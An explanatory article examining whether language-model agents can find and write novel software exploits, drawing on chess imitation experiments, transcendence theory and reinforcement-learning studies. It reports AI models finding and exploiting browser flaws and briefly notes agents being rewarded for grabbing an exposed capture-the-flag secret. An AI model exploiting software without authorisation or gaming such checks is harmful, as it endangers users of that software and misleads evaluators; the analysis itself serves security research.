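# Can language-model agents create novel software exploits? The evidence, and the limits set by human training data

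## What counts as a novel exploit, and why human training data might set a limit

A software exploit is a program or input that uses a mistake in other software to gain something forbidden, such as control of the machine that software runs on. Few people can write one for widely used, heavily reviewed software, and fewer still can do it with a mistake they found themselves. Since 2024 researchers have tested whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do the same. The answer matters for computer security and for an older dispute about machine learning. Language models learn first from text and code that people wrote, and some have argued that this limits them to ordinary human ability. Exploits are an unusually good test of that claim because running one shows whether it works.

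### Flaws, proofs of concept and exploits

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software's security rules forbid. Those rules are often unwritten, so CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference entry from a centre that coordinates reports of flaws, refers to an "explicit or implicit security policy". Its list of causes includes design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and defects in the code.

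A proof of concept is an input that shows a flaw is real, often by crashing the program, without giving an attacker control. An exploit uses a flaw to gain something for the attacker, usually arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code they choose on the target. Another possible gain is privilege escalation, moving from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's.

Suppose a museum has a service door whose latch fails to catch in cold weather. The bad latch is the vulnerability. Someone who pulls the door open on a cold day and sets off the alarm has a proof of concept, because they have shown that the fault is real without stealing anything. An exploit would be a way to steal a painting, which means getting past the alarm, the locked inner rooms and the guard. Those are mitigations, built-in defences that make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it.

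In a web browser, the main mitigation is the sandbox, a compartment that limits what a hijacked part of the program can reach. Firefox runs each website in its own sandbox. Attackers therefore try to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with a flaw in the sandbox, as Firefox's maker, Mozilla, explains in *The zero-days are numbered*. This is an attack chain, a combination in which each flaw or step makes the next possible. Testers can try long chains safely on a cyber range, a simulated computer network.

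Finding a flaw and exploiting it take different skills. Finding one means reading a lot of code and noticing where its author made an assumption that may not hold. Exploiting it means turning an effect that may be tiny and awkward into a useful one despite the mitigations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress, treats the two as separate abilities and warns against conflating them. A model can be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. When the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.6 search Firefox in early 2026, the model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Anthropic then had it try several hundred times to exploit the flaws it had reported, and it succeeded in two cases, both in a test environment without the sandbox. Some of the benchmarks that Epoch AI compares also turn off standard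 mitigations, while others leave them on, so two success rates may measure quite different achievements.

*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) defines an exploit by comparing a program as written, V, with V↓, the version a compiler translates into another language for the machine to run. An attack A on V↓ is an exploit if no surrounding code written in the original language could make V behave in a way that corresponds to what A makes V↓ do. Such an attack produces behaviour that the program as written doesn't contain. The paper calls all such behaviour together the program's "weird machine", a fitting name because writing this kind of exploit amounts to programming a computer that nobody meant to build. The definition is narrower than everyday usage because it excludes logic errors, in which the program correctly carries out a mistake in its source code.

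### How a language model learns, and what makes it an agent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers build a language model. In pre-training, the model processes a vast amount of text and code. It repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to make the actual next token more probable. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

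In post-training, the next stage, developers may train the model further on chosen examples, which is still learning by imitation. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training adjusts it towards attempts that score well. Sometimes the score reflects what human raters prefer. For mathematics and code, it can instead come from an automatic check that the answer is right or the program passes its tests. Nobody then has to show the model how to do the task, and the training signal carries information that no human author put into a text. Much of the later argument depends on how much this adds.

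An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, running commands and reading the results. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the instructions and the repeated attempts. An agent looking for flaws can guess where a mistake lies, run the program to test the guess, and try another if it was wrong. Anthropic found that its models work best when they can check themselves against what it calls a task verifier, a trusted tool that confirms whether the output achieves its goal. Repetition also helps, so results are often reported as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. A model that fails nineteen times in twenty may still be useful to someone who can run a hundred attempts and reliably identify a successful one.

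### The imitation argument

The case for a human ceiling rests on the first stage of training. It runs like this:

1. A language model learns by predicting text and code that people wrote.
2. To predict a writer well is to reproduce what the writer would do, with the writer's knowledge, skill and mistakes.
3. Training of this kind therefore gives a model no reason to acquire abilities that the writers lacked.
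4. On any given subject, most of the writers have ordinary ability.
5. So a language model can do no better than the average human who wrote its training text.

Under strict assumptions a version of this is a theorem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, imagine k experts who all answer the same range of questions, and a model that learns their combined answers perfectly. Asked a question, the model gives each answer as often as the experts did between them. Write R(f) for the average score of an answerer f. Because the model's behaviour is a plain average of the experts' behaviour, so is its score:

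R(model) = [R(f₁) + R(f₂) + … + R(fₖ)] / k

A model that samples its answers in exactly the proportions it learned can't beat the best expert in its training data, because its performance is an average of the experts' performance, and an average can't exceed its largest member. This theorem doesn't apply if the model gives its most probable answer instead, and chess models trained by Zhang and colleagues outplayed every player in their training data.

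The best-known reply is to premise 2. Yudkowsky (2023), a writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. The internet probably contains lists that give the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Someone can write such a list by multiplying, but predicting it from left to right requires factoring each product, which nobody knows how to do in reasonable time for large numbers. Similarly, scientific papers report results that researchers learned from experiments, but a predictor would have to work out those results before seeing them. The training task therefore keeps rewarding improvement well beyond the ability of the people who wrote the text.

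Readers who commented on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted much of this but objected that a real model, with limited size and data, won't necessarily become very capable just because its training task sets no upper limit on ability. One commenter relayed an argument from the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a model writing at length conditions on its own output, so small errors compound and carry it further from the human text it learned from. This worry applies most to a model writing in isolation. An agent that runs a program and reads the real result gets outside correction at each step, though it can still misread the result. Yudkowsky's argument therefore removes a reason to believe in a limit but doesn't provide evidence that any model has exceeded one.

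Premise 1 is no longer a full description, because models now also go through post-training. Some people reply that the later stages only add layers to something that still predicts the next token. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that this confuses levels of description, since a human brain, described at a similarly low level, predicts its next sensory input. This is a fair point, but it is about what to call the system. Experiments are needed to determine whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes better use of those it has.

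### Average, best and collective

The argument's stated limit is the average writer, but people who invoke it shift between three different limits: the average person, the best single person, and everything that people collectively know.

The average person can't write an exploit, so average human ability is a very low limit in this field. It is a low limit in general too. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that a chatbot can converse with equal competence about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, which hardly any individual can do.

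Zhang and colleagues use "transcendence" to mean that a model scores higher than every expert who supplied its data. Abreu and colleagues distinguish three routes to it. In *denoising*, each source makes different mistakes and the mistakes cancel, as in a vote. In *selection*, the model learns to follow the cryptographer on cryptography and the lawyer on law, which works if people write mostly about what they know. In *generalisation*, the model combines pieces of knowledge that no single source had all of. To test denoising, Abreu and colleagues invented fictional facts, so that the model couldn't have seen them before, and created simulated experts who each got only a fifth of the facts right. A small model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

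None of this requires a model to go beyond what people collectively know. In denoising and selection, the right answer was already in the data, and the model only had to pick it out. Zhang and colleagues say that their result offers no evidence of "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising". Generalisation is harder to classify, because the model combines ingredients that each came from some source into an answer that no source had. Collective knowledge can be split into facts and methods. Someone who uses textbook methods to find a mistake that nobody knew about adds a new fact but no new method. Most human research and most security work are of this kind.

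### Four levels of novelty

The word "novel" covers achievements that bear very differently on the imitation argument. Four levels keep them apart:

- Level 1: a new exploit for a published flaw.
- Level 2: an unknown flaw of a known kind.
- Level 3: a new exploitation technique, meaning a way of turning flaws into attacks that specialists had not seen before.
- Level 4: a new kind of flaw, or a new weakness in the mathematics on which security depends, such as the problems that make encryption hard to break.

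The levels measure how far a result departs from what people have published, not how difficult it is. Exploiting a published flaw behind several mitigations can take an expert weeks, while a beginner may find an unknown flaw in neglected software. An unknown flaw of a known kind is a new fact, and new methods begin at level 3.

Evidence for level 1 should be a working exploit against software whose mitigations the testers state. The flaw is an N-day, one that is public and usually patched but still present on machines that have not been updated. Researchers publish descriptions of such flaws, and sometimes complete accounts of how to exploit them, so a model may be recalling what it read in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term data contamination for the general problem that a test measures little if the training data contained its questions. *Assessing Claude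 Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model, when asked to exploit a set of published flaws, in a few cases referred to walkthroughs that people had already written. Testers can reduce the risk by choosing flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

If nobody had reported a flaw, the model can't have remembered the answer from its training text. Opus 4.6 had reproduced many of Firefox's historical vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's researchers couldn't tell how much of that was recall, so they had it search the current version for unreported flaws. The best evidence for a level 2 result is a flaw that the software's makers confirm and fix, with no earlier public report. The flaw's age strengthens this evidence if the code was under heavy review the whole time. The model may well have read the faulty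 code in training, but many skilled people had also read it, looking for mistakes, and missed this one. Age shows much less if nobody had examined the code.

Such a flaw is usually called a zero-day, which means a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers, or an exploit for one. The *zero day attack* entry in the US government's NIST glossary also describes the vulnerability as "previously unknown". But Red Hat, a software company, notes that people also use the term for any flaw without a patch. An unpatched flaw may already be public, so a model's training data could include a description of it.

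A model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has reported, and in that sense Carlini and colleagues are right that the discovery of a zero-day "must be genuine". But an unreported flaw can closely resemble a published one. According to Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021), 6 of the 24 zero-day exploits that defenders caught in real attacks in 2020 were closely related to flaws already public, and some differed from earlier exploits by only a line or two of code. Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* gives 17 of 41 for 2022. Spotting such a variant takes skill in recognising patterns, which professionals also rely on, but it is stronger evidence of how widely the model has read than finding a flaw with no close relative would be.

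New techniques are rare even among the best human attackers. Stone, of Google's Project Zero team, examined all 58 zero-days that defenders detected and disclosed in 2021, and in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (2022) judged that only two stood out as novel. Both were part of the same attack on iPhones. One used a familiar kind of flaw, but the exploit built on it impressed specialists. The other escaped the sandbox using only logic errors, where attackers normally corrupt the program's memory. The sample excludes undetected attacks, which may include the cleverest work. Still, if a model had to produce a new technique to count as expert-level, it would be held to a standard that nearly all of that year's known attacks failed to meet. Running an exploit can show that it works but not that its technique is new, so at level 3 specialists have to compare it with earlier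 work. The strongest sign of novelty is success against a mitigation that had stopped every published method.

Level 4 covers new mathematical weaknesses and new kinds of flaw, which need different evidence. A new mathematical weakness comes with an argument or procedure that people or a proof-checking program can verify line by line, whereas a new kind of flaw is recognized gradually, as reviewers who know what to look for find more examples in unrelated software. Mozilla doubts that AI will uncover forms of vulnerability beyond human understanding, because people design software like Firefox in separate parts so that they can reason about whether it is correct. After fixing 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified in Firefox, its team reported no category of flaw that people can find and the model can't, and no individual flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't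 have found. "Could have found" is a generous test once someone has explained the flaw. Mozilla's design argument is persuasive for a browser, but it doesn't apply to encryption, whose safety depends on certain mathematical problems having no fast solution. For most of those problems, nobody has proved that no fast solution exists.

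## Chess models that outplayed the people they learned from

Researchers can test whether imitation limits a model to the skill of the people it imitates only if they know how skilled those people were. Nobody knows this for most text on the internet, but online chess sites rate every player. Zhang and colleagues used those ratings to train models only on weaker players' games, then measured how well the models played.

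### The experiment

The games came from Lichess, a free chess site where an average player has a rating of about 1500. The researchers used roughly a billion games played there in 2023 to make three training sets, with player ratings capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500. They trained a model, which they called a ChessFormer, on each set. Each model is the same kind of neural network as a chatbot, but very small, with 50 million adjustable settings.

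The model learned by predicting the next character in written records of games, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". The researchers didn't give it the rules, a view of the board, the players' ratings or a reward for winning. It had to learn which moves were legal from the text alone, and it could still write an illegal one. If it failed to produce a legal move in five tries, the researchers scored the game as a loss.

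The researchers measured strength with Glicko-2, a rating system that estimates a player's level, with a margin of error, from results against opponents of known level. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three difficulty settings. The researchers had already estimated Lichess ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140 for these settings by having Stockfish play several hundred games against established bots. Comparisons between the models' ratings and human ratings are therefore only as reliable as this calibration.

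The researchers also varied the temperature from 0.001 to 1.5. This setting controls how strongly a model favours its most likely output. At temperature 1, a ChessFormer plays each move about as often as the players in its data would, while at 0.001 it nearly always plays the most likely move.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although one passage in the paper gives a figure nearer 1450 for the first. Even 1450 is 450 points above the best player in that model's training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 ended roughly level with the strongest players in its data. Models outplayed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures.

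An earlier project had a similar result. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, describes nine models, each trained to predict the moves of players at one rating level between 1100 and 1900. All nine play above the level they learned from. The weakest, trained on players rated 1100 to 1200, consistently reaches about 1500. Zhang and colleagues name this as the main inspiration for their work. Maia is a different kind of network, so the effect doesn't depend on ChessFormer's design.

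### Why the likeliest move can beat every player

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by imagining a beginner who plays chess in front of a large audience of 1000-rated players. At every turn, everyone in the audience shouts out a move, and the beginner plays whichever is loudest. Each audience member blunders once or twice a game, but they seldom blunder at the same moment, so the beginner plays better than any of them.

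A model trained on many players' games learns the mixture of their habits, and lowering the temperature brings it closer to playing the loudest suggestion. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give the usual formula. If the model assigns move m the probability p(m), then at temperature T it plays m with probability

q(m) = p(m)^(1/T) / [p(m₁)^(1/T) + p(m₂)^(1/T) + … + p(mₙ)^(1/T)]

where m₁ to mₙ are all the available moves. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the division rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When T is below 1 the power is above 1, which shrinks small probabilities proportionately more than large ones.

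Suppose the best move has probability 0.4 and three errors have 0.2 each. Ordinary sampling, at T = 1, plays the best move 40% of the time. At T = 0.5 each probability is squared, so the best move has a weight of 0.16 against 0.04 for each error, and the model plays it 0.16/0.28 of the time, or about 57%. The share is about 84% at T = 0.25 and approaches 100% as T approaches 0, which amounts to always choosing the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues rescale slightly differently in their proofs, but their version has the same limit.

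The model is the same at 40% and at 100%, and only the way it chooses from what it learned differs. Its most likely move can be right even if no single player favours that move. Suppose two players each find the right move 40% of the time, and otherwise one always makes error A and the other always makes error B. In an equal mixture of their moves, the right move has probability 0.4 and each error has 0.3, so the right move is the most likely even though each player usually gets it wrong.

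The gains in the chess experiment seem to come from removing errors in this way. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the 1000-capped model's chance of winning after each possible move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that chance by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Those are the positions in which weak players make losing mistakes. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%, so even the improved model usually missed the best move.

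### When most players make the same mistake

The calculation turns around if the errors aren't scattered. Keep the right move at 0.4, but give the remaining 0.6 to a single tempting mistake. Lowering the temperature now makes the model worse:

| Temperature | Right move played, three errors at 0.2 each | Right move played, one error at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
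| Always the likeliest move | 100% | 0% |

*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) uses the same numbers for a model that can either plan its answer or guess. If guessing is initially somewhat more likely than planning, a low temperature makes the model nearly always guess.

Scattered errors can also turn into a shared one when a model writes its answer in pieces. A ChessFormer chooses one character at a time, and low temperature acts on each character separately. Suppose the right move is a queen move, written with a Q, and the three errors are all knight moves, written with an N. The queen move is still the most likely single move, at 0.4. But the most likely first character is N, at 0.6, so a model that always takes the most likely character moves a knight. Karan and Du prove that, in general, lowering the temperature at each step is not the same as favouring the most likely complete answer.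 Longer answers give the two more chances to differ.

Chess players share mistakes. Anderson and colleagues show a position with a tempting wrong move. According to their models, people stop playing it only at a rating of about 1500. Even when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. A vote among players below 1500 would not remove errors like these.

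Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why the third model failed to surpass its players. They say a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. They also measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than a hundred times, and found the least variety in the 1500-capped data. This fits their explanation, but less variety could also mean that better players agree on good moves. Another possible explanation is that a network this small, which isn't shown the board, stops improving near 1500 whatever its data. All three models were the same size and finished near that rating.

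Shared mistakes are also common outside chess. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark study, found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. These voters were models rather than people, but voting fails in both cases because the voters make the same mistakes.

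Software offers older and more direct evidence. Engineers once hoped to make programs reliable by having several people write the same program independently and deciding each output by a vote among the versions. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. As Ganssle, a writer on embedded software, recounts, 27 programmers each wrote a version, each version went through a million tests, and many failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded that independence of errors "does not hold" for the problem they had set. Programmers who tend to make the same mistakes may well overlook the same mistakes when they review code.

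### What the theorem requires

By the theorem in the previous section, a model sampling at temperature 1 can't beat its best source. Zhang and colleagues prove a companion theorem that a model beats every one of its sources at all sufficiently low temperatures if, and only if, always taking its top answer would beat them. They also prove two cases in which the top answer is better.

In one case, all the data comes from a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes answers at random. The random answers spread evenly over the options, so the right answer is always the most likely. In the other case, several specialists each answer perfectly in their own area and guess at random elsewhere. With ten specialists and five possible answers, the one who knows contributes 0.1 to the right answer, and the nine who guess add 0.18 to every answer. The right answer ends up with 0.28 and each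 wrong one with 0.18. One specialist in ten who knows the answer is enough for the model to outperform each of them, as long as the other nine don't favour a particular wrong answer and the test covers more than one area.

These proofs assume that all the sources face the same questions, that each contributes equally, that the model learns their mixture perfectly from unlimited data, and that every test question could have come up in training. The last assumption fails in practice for chess, because after about move 15 most games reach a position that appears nowhere else. The model has no collection of players' choices for that position, so it must use similar positions to estimate how a vote among players would go. Zhang and colleagues found that the network's internal representations placed positions with similar prospects near each other, which suggests how it does this. The chess result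 therefore requires some generalisation to new situations as well as the cancelling of errors.

### Three routes, tested on invented facts

Abreu and colleagues built a setting to separate these effects. They took the structure of a real database of facts and had a language model replace the names with fictional ones, which gave them a network of about 25,000 people, places and things joined by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts, each with some correct and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about this fictional world. The researchers then trained a small language model on the paragraphs and tested it on the true facts.

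In the skill denoising setup, every expert wrote about every topic and made errors at random. The model scored more than 80% only when it gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, it stayed close to the experts' own score of 20%.

For skill selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of some of them. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues derive a necessary condition: across the test questions, the expert who is better on a question must tend to be the one more likely to write about it. Even at the loosest setting, the experiments assumed that experts wrote about a subject they knew nothing about only a fifth as often as one they had mastered. In an earlier analysis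 of the same problem, *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) points out that the people who talk most about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience may be the least accurate.

Skill generalisation is the hardest of the three because no expert knows the answer. For example, one expert might know who wrote a film, and another might know which award that writer won. The test question asks which award the film's writer won. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model on the single facts and on 80,000 combined facts that each lay within one expert's area, then tested it on combinations that crossed areas. It answered 34% correctly, against 20% for a baseline using simple statistics about which names and relations occur together. More varied wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step, here the writer's name, raised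 it to more than 60%. Each half of the question then has an expert who knows the answer, so the problem becomes one of selection.

Abreu and colleagues also give a reason to expect models to combine facts in this way. A model can memorise every combined fact separately, or it can store the single facts and learn a general rule for joining them. The second solution is simpler once the combined examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the rule's added complexity, and they assume that training tends towards simpler solutions. Their experiment had 80,000 combined examples and 54,500 single facts, yet accuracy stayed low when the model didn't write out its steps. Either the rule is hard for a network to learn or the tendency towards simplicity is weaker than they assume.

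### From chess to exploits

A chess model trained only on human games, with no reward for winning, can beat the best players it learned from. This alone refutes the usual form of the imitation argument, which holds that a model cannot surpass the people it imitates. The implications for exploits are less clear, because the effect depends on conditions that chess meets unusually well.

Denoising needs many people attempting the same thing. Large numbers of Lichess players have faced the same openings, and the majority would avoid most blunders. Exploit writing probably has no such crowd. Many more people write ordinary code than attack it, attackers work on different targets, and anyone with a working attack has reasons to keep it secret. Unknown flaws in heavily reviewed software pose a further problem, because every reviewer who passed the code took it to be sound. A model that reproduced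 their majority opinion would report no flaw. This case matches the right-hand column of the table, where nearly all the probability is on the shared error.

Denoising can still help with the routine parts of the work, such as reading documentation, writing test programs and interpreting error messages, which many people have done and written about. Small gains in reliability make a large difference over a long task. If a single mistake ruins a 100-step job, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes about 5% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes about 61%. The difference is smaller in practice because real agents can notice and repair some mistakes.

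Selection suits exploits better because it doesn't need many authors. A few specialists are enough if they write most of what is published on their subject, and people who know nothing about exploiting browsers seldom publish detailed accounts of how to do it. A model could learn the published methods of specialists in browsers, operating systems and networks, a combination hardly any one person knows. That would be enough for many exploits of published flaws. But selection can't supply what the specialists kept to themselves or a flaw that none of them had found.

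Cunningham distinguishes four grades of "superhuman" performance. A model may beat the average person, everyone's averaged answer, the best single person overall, or whoever is best on each particular question. Cunningham argues that cancelling noise and combining specialists can achieve the first three, but that the fourth needs something more, such as generalisation, which fills the gaps between what different people know. Finding a flaw that every reviewer missed meets the fourth standard, at least for that piece of code, so generalisation is the route of the three that could lead to unknown flaws. For example, one specialist may have described how a file format works and another a kind of mistake that programmers make, and only someone who combines the two would see the flaw.

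Generalisation was also the weakest route in the experiments, and a real exploit may need dozens of such combinations, whereas each test question needed only one. The gain from writing down intermediate steps is more likely to carry over to exploits, because agents work that way by default. Agents can also run the program to see whether a step succeeded, which the model in the experiment couldn't do.

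Some of what a model has learned may not appear in its answers if a user asks for it as a human opinion. Cunningham imagines a model trained on many astronomical records that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. If a user asked where Venus will be on a given date, the model would answer as an astronomer would. If the user gave it the beginning of an observation to complete, it might follow the cycle. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* compares a predictor of human error to an actress who can play someone else's mistakes without being equally prone to them. Training text about software includes program outputs and crash reports as well as people's judgements of code, and in principle a model could learn from these how programs behave where reviewers are mistaken. The chess models give reason not to assume that it will. Predicting the moves of 1500-rated players may well reward greater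 skill than theirs, but the model trained to do so played no better than the strongest of them.

*When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, a commentary on the chess experiment, describes the model as a way to extract knowledge that a group of people already had, not as an independent reasoner. This seems correct for chess, and pooled knowledge may be enough for most security work too, but a new exploitation technique is a different case. Abreu and colleagues state that their three routes leave out skill discovery, which is learning an ability that none of the sources had. Chess programs have gone well beyond human play by other means. AlphaZero, for example, far surpassed earlier champion programs, as Zhang and colleagues note in a short history of the field. It learned by reinforcement learning from games against itself, so its training signal came from winning and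 losing rather than from human moves. Testing whether an exploit works can provide the same kind of signal.

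## Reinforcement learning: new abilities, or better use of old ones

Reinforcement learning can train a language model on any task whose result a program can check, much as AlphaZero learned from winning and losing. The program returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a solution that no person would write gets the same reward as a textbook one, and a fluent answer that fails gets no reward. The imitation argument's first premise, that a language model learns by predicting what people wrote, is therefore false for this stage of training.

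In reinforcement learning, the attempts come from a model that pre-training has already shaped. If the model never produces a certain kind of solution, training cannot reward that kind. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

### Checks in software security

Security work suits this kind of training because it has clear outcomes, such as whether a program crashes or an attacker's code runs. In CyberGym, a benchmark of flaws in real software, a proof of concept counts if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the patched version, which rules out most crashes with other causes (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*). Developers also train models on such tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the language model of that name,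 describes reinforcement learning in which agents reproduce known flaws in real projects and an automatic crash check determines the reward.

Crash checks mostly suit mistakes in how a program handles memory, and miss logic errors that let an intruder in without a crash. To check for more than crashes, researchers often borrow the format of capture-the-flag contests, in which entrants attack a prepared target to retrieve a secret text, the flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) warns that checking only whether the agent retrieved the flag ignores how it did so. If a careless setup leaves the flag where anyone can read it, training will reward agents for looking there.

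### What repeated attempts are worth

Most of the dispute is about pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 256 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 23% | 99% |
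| 2% | 2% | 18% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 99.99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a task from 2% to 60%. The average number of attempts it needs falls from 50 to fewer than two. A test that allows 256 attempts would hardly show the improvement, because the model already had about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once before the training. If the success rate is 0%, more attempts don't help, but in practice testers can't tell 0% from a very low rate. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average has about a 77% chance of failing all 256.

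The higher success rate matters more when failure has worse consequences. Someone with a copy of the target program and a reliable way to check whether an exploit works can run an agent thousands of times and keep the one success, so even a 0.1% success rate is useful to anyone who can pay for the runs. Chen and colleagues put the cost of Anthropic's attempts to exploit Firefox flaws at about $4,000, for two successes. An intruder on a live system has fewer tries, because each failure may alert the defenders.

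The gain is far larger over several steps. If an attack needs five steps in a row, with no retries, and the agent gets each one right 2% of the time, about one run in 300 million succeeds. At 60% per step, about one run in 13 succeeds. Running the agent 300 million times would be too expensive, so training that only makes familiar steps more reliable can still make a whole task practical for the first time.

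### The evidence for better use

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models handled mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. Most were versions of the open model Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable settings inside a model. The trained models did better when allowed a single attempt at each problem. With more attempts, up to 1,024, the base models (the versions before this training) caught up and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

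In their most controlled comparison, Yue and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with six different reinforcement learning algorithms and tested it on 821 new competition problems:

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After it, range over six algorithms | 23.8–28.1% | 67.0–69.7% |
| After three times as much training with one of them | 28.3% | 63.9% |

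The base model solved 69% of the problems in 256 attempts. With a 10.2% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them, so it must have had little or no chance on roughly three in ten. Training did not reduce that share. The trained model also solved almost no problems that the base model did not. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those 20.

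Yue and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference from games. A chess or Go program chooses among a limited number of legal moves, but a language model can write vastly more texts, almost all of them nonsense. An attempt that strays far from what the model learned in pre-training nearly always fails, so the rewards go to solutions that the model was already likely to write.

One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems that the base model solved. But their standard was sometimes generous. One solution they print as correct reaches the right answer, 73, through two errors that cancel out. The model adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. According to *Curriculum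 Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), Wen and colleagues (2025) judge the reasoning as well as the answer and reach a more favourable verdict on reinforcement learning. Lucky guesses can't be the whole explanation, though, because the programming results followed the same pattern and a program is very unlikely to pass its tests by luck.

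These findings do not show that models are limited to human ability. The limit that Yue and colleagues measured is what a base model can do in hundreds of attempts, which may be well above what the average author of its training text can do. A security agent that can check its results automatically can also make hundreds of attempts, so its user can get much of that ability without further training.

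### Getting past zero

Cai and colleagues trace the problem to the way a common training method assigns credit. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the method compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

A positive advantage makes an attempt's choices more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. In a group of eight attempts with one success, the success gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a 2% success rate, only about 15% of groups of eight contain a success, and at a 0% rate none do.

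Practice on other problems can still help, since the same parameters produce all of a model's answers. Cai and colleagues gave models up to 256 attempts at each problem. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of one contest's problems that Qwen3-8B could solve rose from 12.2% to 36.7%, while a Llama model's share on another contest fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. The average change over five models and three sets of problems was −0.5 percentage points, close to what Yue and colleagues had found.

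Cai and colleagues then gave each model a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of its ability before continuing with reinforcement learning. The average share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models' average. Across the five models, there were 538 problems that a base model had failed to solve in all 256 attempts, and 226 of them became solvable. The total still unsolved fell only to 350, because the models also lost the ability to solve about 38 others. The worked solutions came from a teacher model, so the experiment shows only that a little outside help can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

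*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model can solve, according to Cai and colleagues' summary. Careful control must matter as much as length, because the model trained longest in Yue and colleagues' comparison solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than those trained for less time.

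### Agents that recover from mistakes

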